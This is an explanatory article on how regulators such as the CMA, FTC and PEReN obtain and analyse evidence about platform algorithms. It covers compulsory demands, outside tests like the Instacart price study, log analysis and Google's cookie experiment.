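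In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the CFPB's supervisory examination. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the bureau, directs it to periodically examine banks with more than $10 billion in assets, as well as certain other lenders and financial firms. Examiners can review a lender's records and systems without alleging any wrongdoing. A firm that refuses them access to records breaks the law, and the basic penalties run from $5,000 a day to $1 million a day for a knowing violation. The FTC has no comparable examination programme for online platforms.

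France has given PEReN a weaker power. A law of October 2021 and a decree of April 2022 allow it to collect publicly accessible data from online platforms automatically for its experiments. A law of May 2024 widened this permission. A draft decree to implement the change, the Ministère de l'économie's *Décret modifiant le décret n° 2022-603 du 21 avril 2022*, would add public research to the permitted purposes and replace "online platforms" with the broader "digital services". It would also change "it informs" to "it may inform" in a passage about the companies, so PEReN could apparently collect data without telling them. None of this obliges a company to hand anything over, so when PEReN needs more than public data, it has to rely on the powers of the regulator it is helping.

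### From "provide your algorithm" to a question an engineer can answer

Suppose the agency investigating the shopping site sends a one-line demand to "provide your algorithm." The company could honestly respond with a short description meant for sellers, or with millions of lines of code that do little without the data they run on. It could also reply that it has no single algorithm. One program might pick a few thousand products, another score them and a third apply business rules to the result. Visitors may also see different versions because the company is testing changes. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) describes the algorithms within large platforms as dynamic and difficult to locate.

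Such a vague demand is also legally weak. When the FTC demands written answers, the U.S. Code requires it to state its questions "with definiteness and certainty" and to set a date for the answers.

Real demands are hard to study because the text of the Commission's requests to platforms is not public, according to Fabbri's *Governing Online Platforms After the Digital Services Act*. The example here is therefore an invented one that shows how a technologist might rewrite a demand.

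1. **Find out what exists.** The agency first asks the company to list the programs that affect the order of search results, the team responsible for each, and the names that its engineers use for them. Later questions can then use the same names.
2. **Fix the versions and the dates.** The demand covers every version of the ranking model that British visitors encountered between 1 March and 31 May, with the date each went live and the share of visitors who got it. Otherwise the company might describe today's model, when an earlier one caused the complaints.
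3. **Ask for the input features.** These are the facts that the model takes into account, such as price or delivery time. The company has to define each one and say where the data come from. A model needs no feature called "own product" to favour the company's goods, since profit margin or use of the company's warehouses could have the same effect.
4. **Ask for the training objective.** This is what the model learned to predict or maximise. A model that predicts purchases may rank products differently from one that maximises profit. The demand also covers any rule that changes the order after the model has scored the products.
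5. **Ask for logs.** For a random sample of 100,000 searches, the company supplies the products considered, their features and scores, their final positions, and what the customer clicked or bought. The demand specifies how to draw the sample, so that the company can't pick flattering searches, and asks for codes in place of customers' names.
6. **Set the format and the deadline.** The agency wants tables that standard software can open, with a note explaining every column. It sets an early date for the list of features and a later one for the logs. If a record is missing, the company must explain why and say where it might be.

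An engineer could start work on this demand the same day. A lawyer could learn to write it, but would have to know that ranking systems usually produce scores and that profit margin can serve as a proxy for ownership. At the CMA, technologists wrote substantial parts of the requests to Google and Amazon about how they detect fake reviews, including the parts seeking data and details of the algorithms. Some of them had worked in technology firms, which Hunt believed gave them a good intuition for what a company can do. That intuition helps an agency judge a company's claim that a table would take six months to produce.

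The CMA sometimes shows companies a draft of a demand before issuing it. The company's engineers can correct a wrong name or suggest a better source, which saves both sides time. The company can also argue for a narrower question, so the agency needs someone at the meeting who can judge whether the technical obstacles the company raises are real.

### Secrets, personal data and servers abroad

Companies often regard their ranking code as a trade secret. Under all three laws, this mainly restricts what an agency can do with the code after obtaining it. The British Act exempts confidential communications with lawyers from disclosure, but not trade secrets. The FTC may not publish trade secrets, and it must usually give a company ten days' notice before releasing a document the company has marked confidential, so that the company has time to go to court. In the EU, professional secrecy binds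 the Commission's staff and any outside experts it appoints, although the Commission can disclose what it needs to prove an infringement.

This protects companies, but it leaves the public with little to check. In 2024, Fabbri argued that enforcement of the Digital Services Act was not transparent or accountable enough, partly because outsiders could not see which evidence led the Commission to open a case. At the time, the Commission had published the full text of only two of its decisions to open proceedings.

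Agencies need to take more care with personal data, such as the home addresses and other private details people type into search boxes. When the CMA compared Google and Bing, it received the search terms in hashed form, meaning that a mathematical function had turned each one into a code. Staff could see when both companies had received the same search but could not read it. Hashing would not have worked if the CMA had needed to know what people were searching for.

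EU law also limits the reuse of evidence. The Commission may use information it obtains through requests, interviews and inspections under the Digital Services Act only for the purposes of that Act. If the documents suggest a breach of competition law, officials would generally have to obtain them again under their competition powers.

Many of the companies that British and European agencies investigate have their engineers and servers in the United States. The 2024 Act lets the CMA demand information stored anywhere. The same applies to the CMA's older power to demand documents in merger and market inquiries through section 109 notices. Privacy World's *Changes to the Updated CMA Guidance* (2025) explains that these notices can now go to people outside the UK. But the CMA can't enter an office in California or compel an engineer there to attend an interview. It can invite the engineer to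 talk voluntarily or require the company to explain in writing.

### Delay, court challenges and fines

None of these laws sets a standard time for answering. The agency chooses a deadline, which under the Digital Services Act has to be reasonable, and the company often asks for more time. The process can still be fairly quick. The Commission sent X, formerly Twitter, a request on 12 October 2023 and opened formal proceedings on 18 December, based partly on the company's answers. Such proceedings have no legal deadline.

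A company that objects to an FTC demand normally has up to 20 days to ask the agency to change or withdraw it. The deadline for the disputed parts is paused until the FTC decides, but the company must still answer the rest. If the company loses and still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court for an order, and the company is in contempt only if it disobeys that order. In one example from papers collected by Cole, Kraver and Nash (2025), the FTC rejected a petition from Leader Automotive Group, a car dealer, and asked a court to enforce the demand.

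Companies can also dispute whether an agency has the power at all. BMW and Volkswagen challenged the CMA's authority to demand documents from overseas companies in competition cases, and won the first round in 2023 before the Court of Appeal sided with the CMA (McQuail, Ross and colleagues, 2024, *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*). The 2024 Act then largely settled the matter by expressly covering foreign companies that are under investigation or have a connection with the UK.

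Penalties for withholding information have often been too small to worry a large company. The FTC Act set the charge for a late section 6(b) report at $100 a day, starting only after a 30-day warning. Inflation adjustments have raised it to several hundred dollars a day, which a company with $100 billion in annual revenue earns in less than a second. A contempt of court finding is a much more serious threat, but takes longer to obtain. In Britain, the maximum fine for ignoring the CMA's investigators was £30,000, plus £15,000 a day, until the 2024 Act raised it to 1% of global turnover, plus 5% of daily turnover, according to Travers Smith's *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. In consumer cases, the limit is £30,000 or 1% of turnover, whichever is greater, according to the law firm Beale & Co.

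In October 2021 the CMA fined Facebook about £51 million for breaching an order made during the inquiry into its purchase of Giphy, a library of animated images. The order required Facebook to keep the two businesses separate and to report regularly on how it was doing so, and most of the fine was for refusing to report in full. Hunt later cited the case in Information Age's *Tech leader profile* as proof that companies "can't just say no". But the CMA could fine Facebook this much only because the company had broken a merger order, for which the limit was 5% of turnover. If Facebook had ignored an ordinary request for information, the old maximum of £30,000 would have applied. The £51 million fine was still equal to only about seven hours of Facebook's revenue in 2020.

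The new limits are much harder to dismiss. A company with a turnover of £100 billion could face a fine of £1 billion for withholding information from the CMA, and nearly £14 million for each further day. Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the daily fine covers only the days after the CMA has served a provisional penalty notice. The Commission must likewise send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 14 days to respond before imposing a fine.

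## How do investigators test a system from the outside?

Investigators can start testing a system from the outside on the day they become suspicious, because they need only what it already shows to visitors. Drafting a compulsory demand and arguing over it can take months. In an outside test, investigators choose inputs, such as searches or types of customer, record what the system returns for each, and compare the results. The CMA thought this approach could reveal many of the harms it had identified, though an outsider usually sees the combined result of several programs and can't easily separate their effects.

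### Scraping and programming interfaces

Suppose the agency investigating the shopping site wants to know where the site's own products rank. The team lists 500 common searches and writes a program to scrape the results. It runs every search at the same hours each day, records each product's position, seller, price, delivery time and customer rating, and saves a copy of the page because the site may change. Even if the site's own products rank above similar rivals, the company may have a good reason that the page doesn't show, such as fewer returns.

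France's PEReN has built scrapers for several public bodies. PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2022* describes a study of popular products on marketplaces in France, Germany and Italy, which used the postal addresses sellers put online to estimate where they were based. In 2023 PEReN built a tool for the consumer protection directorate that saves influencers' "stories", posts that soon disappear, so that inspectors can look for misleading promotions. Another tool measures features of cookie banners, such as the size and contrast of the buttons, on a very large number of French websites. It can repeat the measurements over time, which would be tedious to do by hand.

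Scraped pages sometimes lack the information investigators most need. According to the CMA, researchers collected profiles, ratings and search positions from two freelance marketplaces to look for bias by perceived gender or race. If a profile doesn't mention race, a researcher has to infer it, perhaps from a photo. Software can label thousands of photos quickly, but the CMA warned that it may have the same biases the researcher is trying to measure.

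Many services also have a public programming interface that lets other software request data directly. An investigator sends a query, stores the answer, then changes one input and sends the query again, much as evaluators test AI models by sending them prompts. The answers arrive in a tidy format, but they may differ from what customers see in the app. French law places duties on route planners concerning their use of main and secondary roads. To study these planners, PEReN collected routes from their websites, mobile apps and programming interfaces, then matched the routes with maps to classify each road. The software worked, but PEReN had too little data to do more than limited checks on whether the planners obeyed the law.

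If a service has no suitable interface, investigators can sometimes write a program that imitates its app. The CMA cites researchers who studied Uber's surge pricing this way in 2015. Pricing systems respond to too many combinations of place, time and demand to try them all, so PEReN developed methods that adapt the queries automatically and need fewer of them. At a public event in 2022, PEReN gave 24 programmers an invented meal-delivery platform and asked them to work out which pricing method applied to each restaurant. An invented platform is good for practice because the organisers know the right answer.

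### Test accounts that differ in one trait

A scraper with a single browser sees only one version of a personalised page. To find out whether a site treats customers differently, investigators compare test accounts:

1. They choose one trait, such as a history of visiting luxury-goods websites.
2. They create two accounts that match in everything else, including device, browser, location and age of account.
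3. They give the trait to one of the accounts. Changing a location takes minutes, but for a browsing history an automated browser has to visit the right websites first.
4. They load the same page from both accounts at the same moment and record any difference.
5. They do the same with a second pair of accounts that are identical in every respect.
6. They repeat the exercise, preferably with fresh accounts, until they have enough comparisons.

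PEReN used a version of this method for the French data protection authority, which wanted to know how much a visitor's consent to cookies was worth to advertisers. Automated visitors accepted or refused cookies, browsed websites about luxury goods, travel, entertainment or children, and put products in a basket. PEReN recorded what advertisers bid to show each one an advertisement.

Investigators can use free tools for some tests. The CMA mentions OpenWPM, from Princeton, which gives simulated users a browsing history, and AdFisher, which compares the advertisements shown to simulated users of different genders and ages. But PEReN found that the code for a test profile depends heavily on the platform, so it gave up on a universal tool and decided to build profiles case by case.

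### How many comparisons are enough?

Two identical accounts can see different prices because the site may be testing prices on random visitors, or one of its servers may have received an update a few seconds before another. Suppose prices differ in 10% of comparisons between identical accounts and in 15% of comparisons between accounts that differ in one trait. The trait then accounts for the extra five percentage points, and investigators need enough comparisons to distinguish that difference from chance.

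They first have to decide how often they are willing to be wrong. With a 5% significance level, they would wrongly report a gap in 5% of tests if the trait made no difference. With 80% power, they would detect a real gap of this size in 80% of tests. The corresponding values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of comparisons needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 682

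The middle bracket measures how much the two results vary by chance, and the last one is the gap. A slightly more exact formula, which uses the average of the two rates to set the threshold for significance, gives 686. The investigators therefore need about 690 comparisons between identical accounts and another 690 between accounts that differ in the trait. Each comparison involves two accounts, so the test takes 2,760 page views. A program that makes one comparison a minute would finish in 23 hours.

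Smaller gaps take many more comparisons to find. If the rates were 10% and 20%, investigators would need about 200 comparisons in each group, but with rates of 10% and 12.5% they would need about 2,500. Small tests can also be falsely reassuring. With only 100 comparisons in each group, investigators would miss the original five-point gap about four times in five.

Investigators need the identical pairs to measure how often prices differ for reasons unrelated to the trait. In a typical result, prices would differ in about 104 of the 690 comparisons between accounts with and without the trait, and about 69 times between identical accounts. Roughly two-thirds of the 104 differences would therefore have happened anyway. Without the identical pairs, the investigators might blame the trait for all 104, and the company might dismiss them all as chance. The identical pairs also have to run at the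 same time as the others, since a site may test more prices in one week than in the next. Hannák and colleagues developed a method for separating personalisation from this kind of noise on shopping sites in 2014, and the CMA cites it as evidence that outside testing can work.

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. If a site assigns each account to a price group and uses that group's prices for every product, checking 20 products on one pair of accounts is closer to one comparison than to 20.

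### Mystery shoppers and donated data

Test accounts are easy to create in large numbers, but they imitate people poorly. A mystery shopper is a real person who follows a script, such as searching for a particular hotel on a particular evening, and reports what the site showed. The shopper has a real device and years of real browsing history, which an automated account lacks. The CMA has used mystery shoppers to learn how people use comparison websites, and has run a study of personalisation similar to the European Commission's test of 160 sites.

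But two real shoppers differ in hundreds of ways, so a difference between their prices doesn't reveal which trait caused it. Investigators can instead have each shopper load the page twice, once in their usual browser and once in a clean one with no history. If the prices differed more often between these two browsers than between two clean ones, that would suggest the site uses something in the shopper's history.

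Volunteers can also donate data from their everyday use of a service. They may install a browser extension that records what a site shows them, or use their legal right to download their data from a company and pass on the file. Investigators remove names and other private details, then compare the volunteers' records. PEReN began work on such a tool for people who find work through online platforms. The tool would let workers see the data in their accounts, anonymise it, and send it to an organisation that combines many workers' records.

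Donated data can cover months of ordinary use, which no script can reproduce. But volunteers may not be typical users, and the files they download contain only what the company included. PEReN has also compared the data that platforms collect about users with the data they return on request, a sensible check before relying on such files.

### The Instacart test

In September 2025, three American non-profits used volunteers to test prices on Instacart, a grocery delivery platform. Consumer Reports, which tests products for the public, worked with Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, and More Perfect Union, a journalism organisation. In 2022, Instacart had bought Eversight, whose software helps retailers experiment with prices.

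Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests of Instacart prices at three Safeway and two Target stores. In four of them, volunteers joined a video call, chose the same store on Instacart, and put the same 18 to 20 products in their baskets at the same time. They sent in screenshots of the prices but bought nothing. The fifth group did this together in a conference room, so that differences in location could not explain differences in price. The investigators could use only 193 of the 437 participants' submissions, including 14 from the conference room, because many of the others had missing screenshots, the wrong size of product or the wrong store.

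About 74% of the products had more than one price. For those products, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. A box of corn flakes at one Safeway in Washington cost $2.99, $3.49 or $3.69, depending on who was looking. The table gives the lowest and highest basket totals that Groundwork Collaborative lists for each store, and the gap calculated from them.

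| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

These gaps average 6.3%, slightly less than the "about 7%" in the study, possibly because the study leaves some totals out of its text. The team also estimated that the price differences could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a family spends on groceries. This estimate compares a family that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest. If Instacart assigned prices at random, most families would pay an amount in between.

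The team then checked whether prices varied with shoppers' age, race, gender, income or previous use of Instacart, and found only small differences, none of them statistically significant. This fits Instacart's explanation that it assigned customers to price groups at random and used no personal data, but doesn't prove it. With 193 people spread over five tests, the team could have missed a small effect, and it had not asked the Safeway shoppers about their shopping history. Instacart also said that brands using its advertising product might use behavioural data to decide on discounts.

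Gardner and Gedye (2026), in *Same Cart Different Price*, described the tests to a United Nations working group as "controlled experiments". The team controlled the store, the products and the time, but the shoppers used their own accounts, so the tests were closer to mystery shopping than to a comparison of test accounts. That was enough for the main finding. An investigator looking only for personalisation might have subtracted the random differences as noise, but in this case they were the price experiment.

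All three organisations were critical of such pricing, and Groundwork Collaborative's report calls for action against it. But the basic result doesn't depend on trusting them, because Instacart confirmed that the experiments existed. It described them as short tests by 10 retail partners, and said that it had also been testing how much to add to Target's prices.

### What Instacart and the FTC did next

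The findings came out on 9 December 2025. Eight days later, Reuters reported that the FTC had sent Instacart a civil investigative demand, and one of its unnamed sources said the agency wanted information about Eversight, according to Inside Retail's *FTC reportedly probing Instacart’s controversial AI pricing tool*. The FTC would not confirm an investigation but said it was "disturbed" by what it had read in the press. On 22 December, Instacart ended the program that showed customers different prices for the same product at the same store, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

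Instacart told Consumer Reports that retailers and brands could still test promotions and discounts on its customers, according to *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. In the September tests, every shopper at one Washington Safeway saw ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price varied from $5.29 to $5.59, so some people seemed to be getting a better deal than others.

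Instacart also agreed that December to pay $60 million in refunds, but that settlement concerned false advertising, refunds and subscriptions, not the price tests (Diallo, 2025, *FTC Says Instacart to Pay $60 Million in Lawsuit Settlement*).

The FTC then addressed pricing more generally, proposing a policy statement on personalised pricing on 19 August 2026. The House Oversight Committee (2026), which was also investigating the practice, confirmed the date in a letter. According to PPC Land's *Retailers face FTC enforcement over undisclosed personalized pricing*, the statement would treat a failure to disclose personalised prices as a likely breach of the FTC Act, but would not create a rule or ban anything. Random price tests that use no personal data might fall outside it.

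In October the agency used section 6(b) to order nine companies, including Instacart, Uber, Delta and Walmart, to explain how they set prices. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, reported that each company had 45 days to respond and that the FTC had announced no findings against any of them. No public evidence proves that the volunteers' screenshots led to these orders, since politicians and state officials were also pressing for action. But organisations with no legal power to compel disclosure had produced specific evidence before the reported demand to Instacart.

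### What an outsider cannot establish

The Instacart test could not show why prices differed. At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of the shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, $4.89, and 8% saw the lowest, $3.99. Instacart may have raised the price for most people or cut it for a few, and the screenshots would look the same either way. Test accounts provide better evidence of cause, because investigators can change one trait and see whether the price changes. Even then, a site that charges more in one district may be exploiting its residents or covering a higher delivery cost. Intent is even harder to establish and usually requires internal documents or testimony.

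Investigators also learn little from outside tests about how a system affects its real users. The volunteers stopped before paying, so nobody learned whether a higher price made people buy less or shop elsewhere. Instacart could find out by comparing purchases across its price groups. Some effects arise only when several companies' systems interact. The CMA notes that if pricing programs stop undercutting one another, an outsider may see that prices have risen but struggle to work out what each program contributed.

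Systems that learn from long histories are especially hard to test, because a recommendation system may draw on years of a person's clicks while a test account may be a week old. PEReN had a related problem when it used simulated users on a video platform to look for "filter bubbles", in which a user sees little except one subject. Its first tool judged each video's subject by the written description, but the descriptions were a poor guide to the content, so PEReN had to start analysing the videos themselves.

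Companies can also detect testers. Automated accounts tend to load pages too quickly or too regularly, and many sites block them to keep out spammers and rivals. A company could instead let suspected testers in and show them its ordinary prices, which would be worse because the investigators might not notice. One way to check is to compare some of the automated results with screenshots from real customers. In France, PEReN has had some legal protection from blocking. It said in its 2022 report that platforms had to cooperate with an experiment and could not block it. In return, PEReN had to destroy the data afterwards and could give regulators only the finished tool. Under a decree that the government issued in August 2025, it can scrape public data for its experiments.

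Despite these limits, investigators can test a system from the outside without the company's agreement or even its knowledge, which no compulsory power allows. They still have to obey data protection law and avoid overloading a site, but they don't have to wait for a court or trust the company's account of its own system. They can also repeat a test after a company promises to change, as anyone with enough volunteers could now do with Instacart's prices.

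An outside test can also justify a compulsory demand and make it more precise. Before September 2025, an agency could only have asked Instacart in general terms whether it experimented with prices. With the screenshots, the agency could ask for the price group of every account that viewed the Seattle Safeway on 4 September, the rule that assigned accounts to groups, and the data the rule used.

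## How do investigators examine a system from the inside?

Volunteers' screenshots can show that Instacart charged different prices, but investigators need the company's records to see how it assigned customers to those prices. Once an agency has such records, its technologists can read design documents, question engineers, analyse logs, review code, re-run a model on inputs they choose, or have the company run a new experiment. Each of these methods examines the system in more depth than the one before, and generally needs more skill, time and help from the company.

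### Documents and the people who wrote them

Design documents explain what engineers meant to build, and experiment reports record what the company learned when it tried a change. In the shopping-site case, a report might show that moving the site's own products up two places raised profits but led customers to return more goods. That would be good evidence of what managers knew when they approved the change. Reading these documents requires little beyond staff time, but a document may describe a feature that the company never launched.

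The CMA relied on documents when it reviewed Facebook's purchase of Giphy. Other apps used Giphy's software to fetch animated images, so Giphy could collect data about those apps and their users. A CMA data scientist worked out what data the software could collect, then read Giphy's internal documents to see how the company used it. Hunt reports that Facebook might have been able to use the data to follow usage trends in rival apps in real time, though imprecisely. The evidence did not prove that Facebook would do so.

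In interviews, engineers can explain which documents are out of date and why the team changed its mind. An interview takes only a few hours, but the questioner must be able to tell when an answer is incomplete. According to Hunt, technologists at the CMA caught some misleading technical statements by challenging companies' interpretations and asking follow-up questions during meetings. In the CMA's work on fake reviews, the technologists also assessed the technical reasons eBay and Facebook gave for limits on what the companies could remove.

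Suppose the shopping site says that it can't reproduce its ranking from March because the model updates every hour. A lawyer might accept this, but a technologist would know that companies often keep old versions of a model in case an update goes wrong, and would ask how the engineers would restore last Tuesday's version. If they could restore it in ten minutes, the company's statement was misleading, even though the model does update every hour. The agency could then demand the stored version from March.

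### What bulk logs can prove

Investigators can use logs, which are a system's records of its activity, to prove what the system did and how often, for millions of customers rather than a few hundred volunteers. Logs take a lot of work to use, because the company's engineers have to extract them, the agency has to store them securely, and its data scientists have to learn what every column means before they can trust a result.

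The best-documented example is the CMA's study of digital advertising, which ran from July 2019 to July 2020. The CMA's *Online platforms and digital advertising* (2020) examined the power of Google and Facebook in search, social media and advertising. With the four terabytes of data it had obtained, the agency compared Google's searches and advertising prices with Bing's, traced the fees Google took from online advertising, and reanalysed an experiment on tracking cookies.

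The CMA wanted data on individual transactions from the companies, although totals and averages would have been less work. *Opening the Black Box* (Thornton, Jenkins and colleagues, 2020) explains that individual transactions let staff change the analysis as they learned more and share their code with the companies, which made errors less likely. The paper found that regulators could readily do this work because of free software and cheap cloud computing. All four authors worked at the CMA and so were judging their own agency's work, but the agency did complete the analyses within a 12-month study.

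### A week of searches on Google and Bing

Search engines improve their results by learning which links people click. The CMA suspected that Google's size gave it data that smaller rivals could not match, especially on rare queries, where each extra click is most useful. It therefore collected, in hashed form, every UK search on Google and Bing during one week of 2020. Google had 3 to 4 billion searches and Bing had 100 to 200 million.

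Hunt looked at the "tail" of each engine's searches, meaning the least common 30%. Only 0.95% of the searches in Google's tail also appeared on Bing, while over 30% of those in Bing's tail appeared on Google. Dividing 30 by 0.95 gives about 32, and Hunt concluded that Google had over 30 times better data on rare queries.

Most of that ratio follows from Google's size. The CMA's *Appendix I* gives the totals only as ranges, but its percentages imply that Google handled about 17 times as many searches as Bing. If Bing's tail contained 100 searches, Google's would contain 1,700, because each tail is 30% of its engine's searches. Bing saw 0.95% of Google's tail, or about 16 searches, and Google saw just over 30 of Bing's 100. The matched counts therefore differ by a factor of only about two. The remaining factor of 17 comes from dividing Bing's matches by a tail 17 times as large.

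Size may also explain the remaining factor of two. If people search for the same things on both engines, a query that comes up once on Bing will come up about 17 times on Google. Google has then seen this query from Bing's tail, but too often for it to be in Google's own tail. The published figures can't show whether this accounts for the whole difference.

Queries that both engines received made up 2.1% of the distinct queries on Google's list and 33.5% of those on Bing's. The second share is 16 times the first because Google's list was 16 times as long. The ratio would be the same however many queries the lists shared.

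None of this refutes the CMA's argument that scale itself gives Google an advantage, and Google did have far more data on rare queries. But "30 times better" suggests a difference in usefulness, and the CMA had measured only how much the two sets of queries overlapped. Among all searches, common and rare, 69% of Bing's were for queries that Google also received, and 47% of Google's were for queries that Bing also received.

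Hashing also limited what the CMA could learn. The companies supplied queries as people had typed them, so a misspelled word counted as a different query, and staff who saw only codes could not correct it. The CMA expected that correcting the spelling would have increased the overlap. It also found an odd dip in the results for moderately common queries on Bing, which it could not explain without reading the queries.

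Google argued that more data would not help its rivals much. It said that Bing's results had not improved after a 2010 deal with Yahoo doubled the number of queries it received. It also said that after the 2011 tsunami in Japan, Google returned relevant results within 24 minutes, while Bing was still returning irrelevant ones 650 hours later. The CMA replied that Bing remained much smaller than Google even after the Yahoo deal, and that Google may have handled the tsunami better because of what it had learned from earlier searches.

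The logs showed that Google had more data, but not how much this improved its search engine. Tests of search quality did not settle that question either. In Microsoft's research, 42% of users preferred Google's results and 23% preferred Bing's when they could see the brands, compared with 37% and 35% when the brands were hidden. Google's tests showed a clearer lead for Google. None of this research separated rare queries from common ones, so the CMA had to rely on academic studies and companies' submissions for evidence on whether more data leads to better results.

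### Higher prices, but no hidden fees

The CMA used the same week of searches to compare what advertisers paid. It compared prices on the two engines query by query, with separate results for phones and desktop computers. Average prices would have been misleading because a click from someone looking for a mortgage is worth more than one from someone looking for song lyrics. Google charged 30% to 40% more per click for the top advertisement.

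A click on Google might be worth more, for example because its users buy more. To allow for this, the CMA compared the price of each click with the winning advertiser's bid, which is usually higher. Advertisers on Google paid a larger share of their bids, by 20% to 30% on phones and 10% to 20% on desktops. This supports the view that Google's market power raised prices, but bids are an imperfect measure of what a click is worth. Between 40% and 50% of Google's British search revenue came from advertisers who let Google's software set their bids, and the CMA could not tell those bids from the ones people set.

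The analysis of fees was more favorable to Google. Newspapers and other publishers sell advertising space through a chain of intermediaries, many of them owned by Google, and some suspected that Google was taking hidden fees. The CMA obtained several billion records of bids from a week in March 2020 and traced payments from advertiser to publisher. When advertisers' spending passed through Google's tools at both ends of the chain, Google kept about 30% of it, in line with or slightly below other market estimates. Thornton and colleagues found no evidence that Google systematically charged more than its competitors. Outsiders could not have ruled this out, because neither the advertiser nor the publisher sees the whole chain.

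### Why source code seldom settles a case

Logs show results but not always the reasons for them. Google adjusts the price of an advertisement based on its quality, and Thornton and colleagues noted that nobody can work out how from auction outcomes alone. To find the reasons, investigators may need the source code, the instructions that programmers write. Code can prove that a rule exists and show when it applies. If a programmer has exempted the shopping site's own products from a penalty, a reviewer can find the line of code that exempts them.

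Reviewing code is slow and needs specialists. A large ranking system may have millions of lines written by hundreds of people, and the company may insist that reviewers read it in a secure room. Even after that work, the code often doesn't show how the system treats customers.

Investigators may need data as well as code. In a machine-learning system, programmers write the code that trains the model, but the model's behaviour depends on numbers it has learned from past examples. Suppose a shopping site used to put its own products first, and customers mostly clicked on them for that reason. A model trained on those clicks may keep putting the site's products first, even though no line of code mentions ownership.

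A system's behavior also depends on its settings. The code might multiply each product's profit margin by a weight that managers set in a separate file. Margins have no effect if the weight is zero but could dominate the ranking if it is higher, even though the code is the same.

The last reason is live experiments. Google runs so many of these that two people searching at the same moment could easily be using different versions. A reviewer needs to know which version each person saw, and that information is in the logs.

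When the CMA investigated how Meta, Facebook's parent company, used advertising data, it learned that it needed more than a general explanation of a system. The team began with technology insight advisers, then added a data scientist with long experience of machine learning, including at technology firms. Hunt credits him with important lines of inquiry that the team could not otherwise have pursued, but doesn't describe them.

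### Re-running a model

Investigators can avoid some of these problems by running the model themselves. In the shopping-site case, they would take 10,000 searches from the logs and feed them into the version of the model that was live at the time. They would first change nothing and check whether the model puts the products in the order customers saw. If it doesn't, they are missing something, perhaps a setting or another program that rearranges the results.

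Once the orders match, the investigators can change one input and run the same searches again. They might relabel the site's own products as a rival's and leave price, delivery time and ratings alone. If the products fall by four places on average, the label caused the fall, because nothing else changed. If they don't move, the investigators would then test proxies for ownership, such as use of the company's warehouses.

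Re-running a model gives stronger evidence of cause than logs or code usually can, and no customer has to see a worse page. But it works only if the company has kept the old model and the data it used at the time. A large model may also depend on so many other programs that it can run only on the company's own machines. The agency then needs a way to check that the company ran the right version. Re-running a model also can't show how customers would have responded to the new order.

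### Google's cookie experiment

To learn how people respond to a change, investigators need an experiment on the live system. An experiment can prove that the change caused an effect, which is rarely possible with logs, but it is the most intrusive method and potentially the most expensive. The CMA could not yet order an experiment during its advertising study, so it used Google's trial on tracking cookies.

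Google wanted to know how much revenue publishers would lose if advertisers could no longer use third-party cookies. Between May and August 2019, it stopped its advertising systems from using these cookies for a small, randomly chosen group of users. Ravichandran and Korula's *Effect of disabling third-party cookies on publisher revenue* (2019) reported that the 500 largest publishers earned 52% less on average from these users. Both researchers worked for Google, which had an interest in showing that cookies were valuable.

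The CMA asked for the British data so that it could check. Google had already deleted some of the records in the ordinary course of business, but kept the rest and extended the experiment into September. The CMA's *Appendix F* shows how much the result depended on the method.

| What the CMA compared | Change in publishers' revenue |
|---|---|
| Ads on the 500 highest-earning publishers, the closest match to Google's method | −36.4% |
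| All recorded ads | −42.3% |
| Ads shown to users with cookies, after excluding outliers and sales where only Google lost access to the cookie | −50.9% |
| The same, added up for each page visit | −52.3% |
| The same, plus an estimate of visits on which no ad appeared | −69.9% |
| The same, using a machine-learning method | −72.4% |

The largest increase, from 52% to 70%, came from correcting for page visits missing from the data. Google recorded a visit only if it had helped to sell at least one advertisement on the page. When blocking a cookie meant that no advertisement sold, the visit disappeared from the records and the loss looked smaller than it was. The CMA estimated how many visits were missing by comparing the two groups, then added them back with revenue of zero. But Google's rivals may have sold advertisements on some of those pages, earning the publisher some revenue, so the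 CMA called its 70% figure "likely to be an upper bound".

The experiment covered more than a million page visits, so the margin of error on that figure was only about one percentage point either way. But the choice of method changed the estimate by 36 points. An agency that had received only Google's summary could not have seen how much the result depended on the method.

### Did targeting raise prices by 70%?

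Hunt describes the result in one passage of the paper as a rise of roughly 70% in the price of advertising because of targeting, and in another as a 70% fall in publishers' revenue when Google blocked cookies. These effects are very different in size. If a publisher earns £100 with cookies and loses 70%, it has £30 left, and going from £30 back to £100 is a rise of 233%. If targeting had raised revenue by 70%, removing it would have cut revenue by only 41%.

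*Appendix F* supports the second version. The CMA measured a 69.9% fall in what publishers earned per page visit, which depends on both the number of advertisements sold and the price of each. Its closest measure of price, the payment to publishers for each advertisement sold, fell by 50.9%, which means cookies roughly doubled the price on that measure. The claim that targeting raised prices by 70% matches neither result and seems to be a mistake in summarising them. Thornton and colleagues had described the finding correctly two years earlier.

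Even the correct figure measures only the effect of blocking cookies for a few users. Advertisers in Google's experiment could still track almost everyone else, so they had little reason to bid for those few. If every user's cookies disappeared, advertisers might choose advertisements to suit the page or find other ways to track people. The CMA warned that the experiment could not show what would happen in that case.

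The result also applies only to advertisements on publishers' websites. Search advertising depends less on personal data because a query such as "cheap flights to Rome" already shows what the person wants. In another Google experiment, switching off targeting by demographics, interests or past visits cut search advertising revenue by no more than 5% in each case, according to Britain's submission in the OECD's *Competition in Digital Advertising Markets* (2020).

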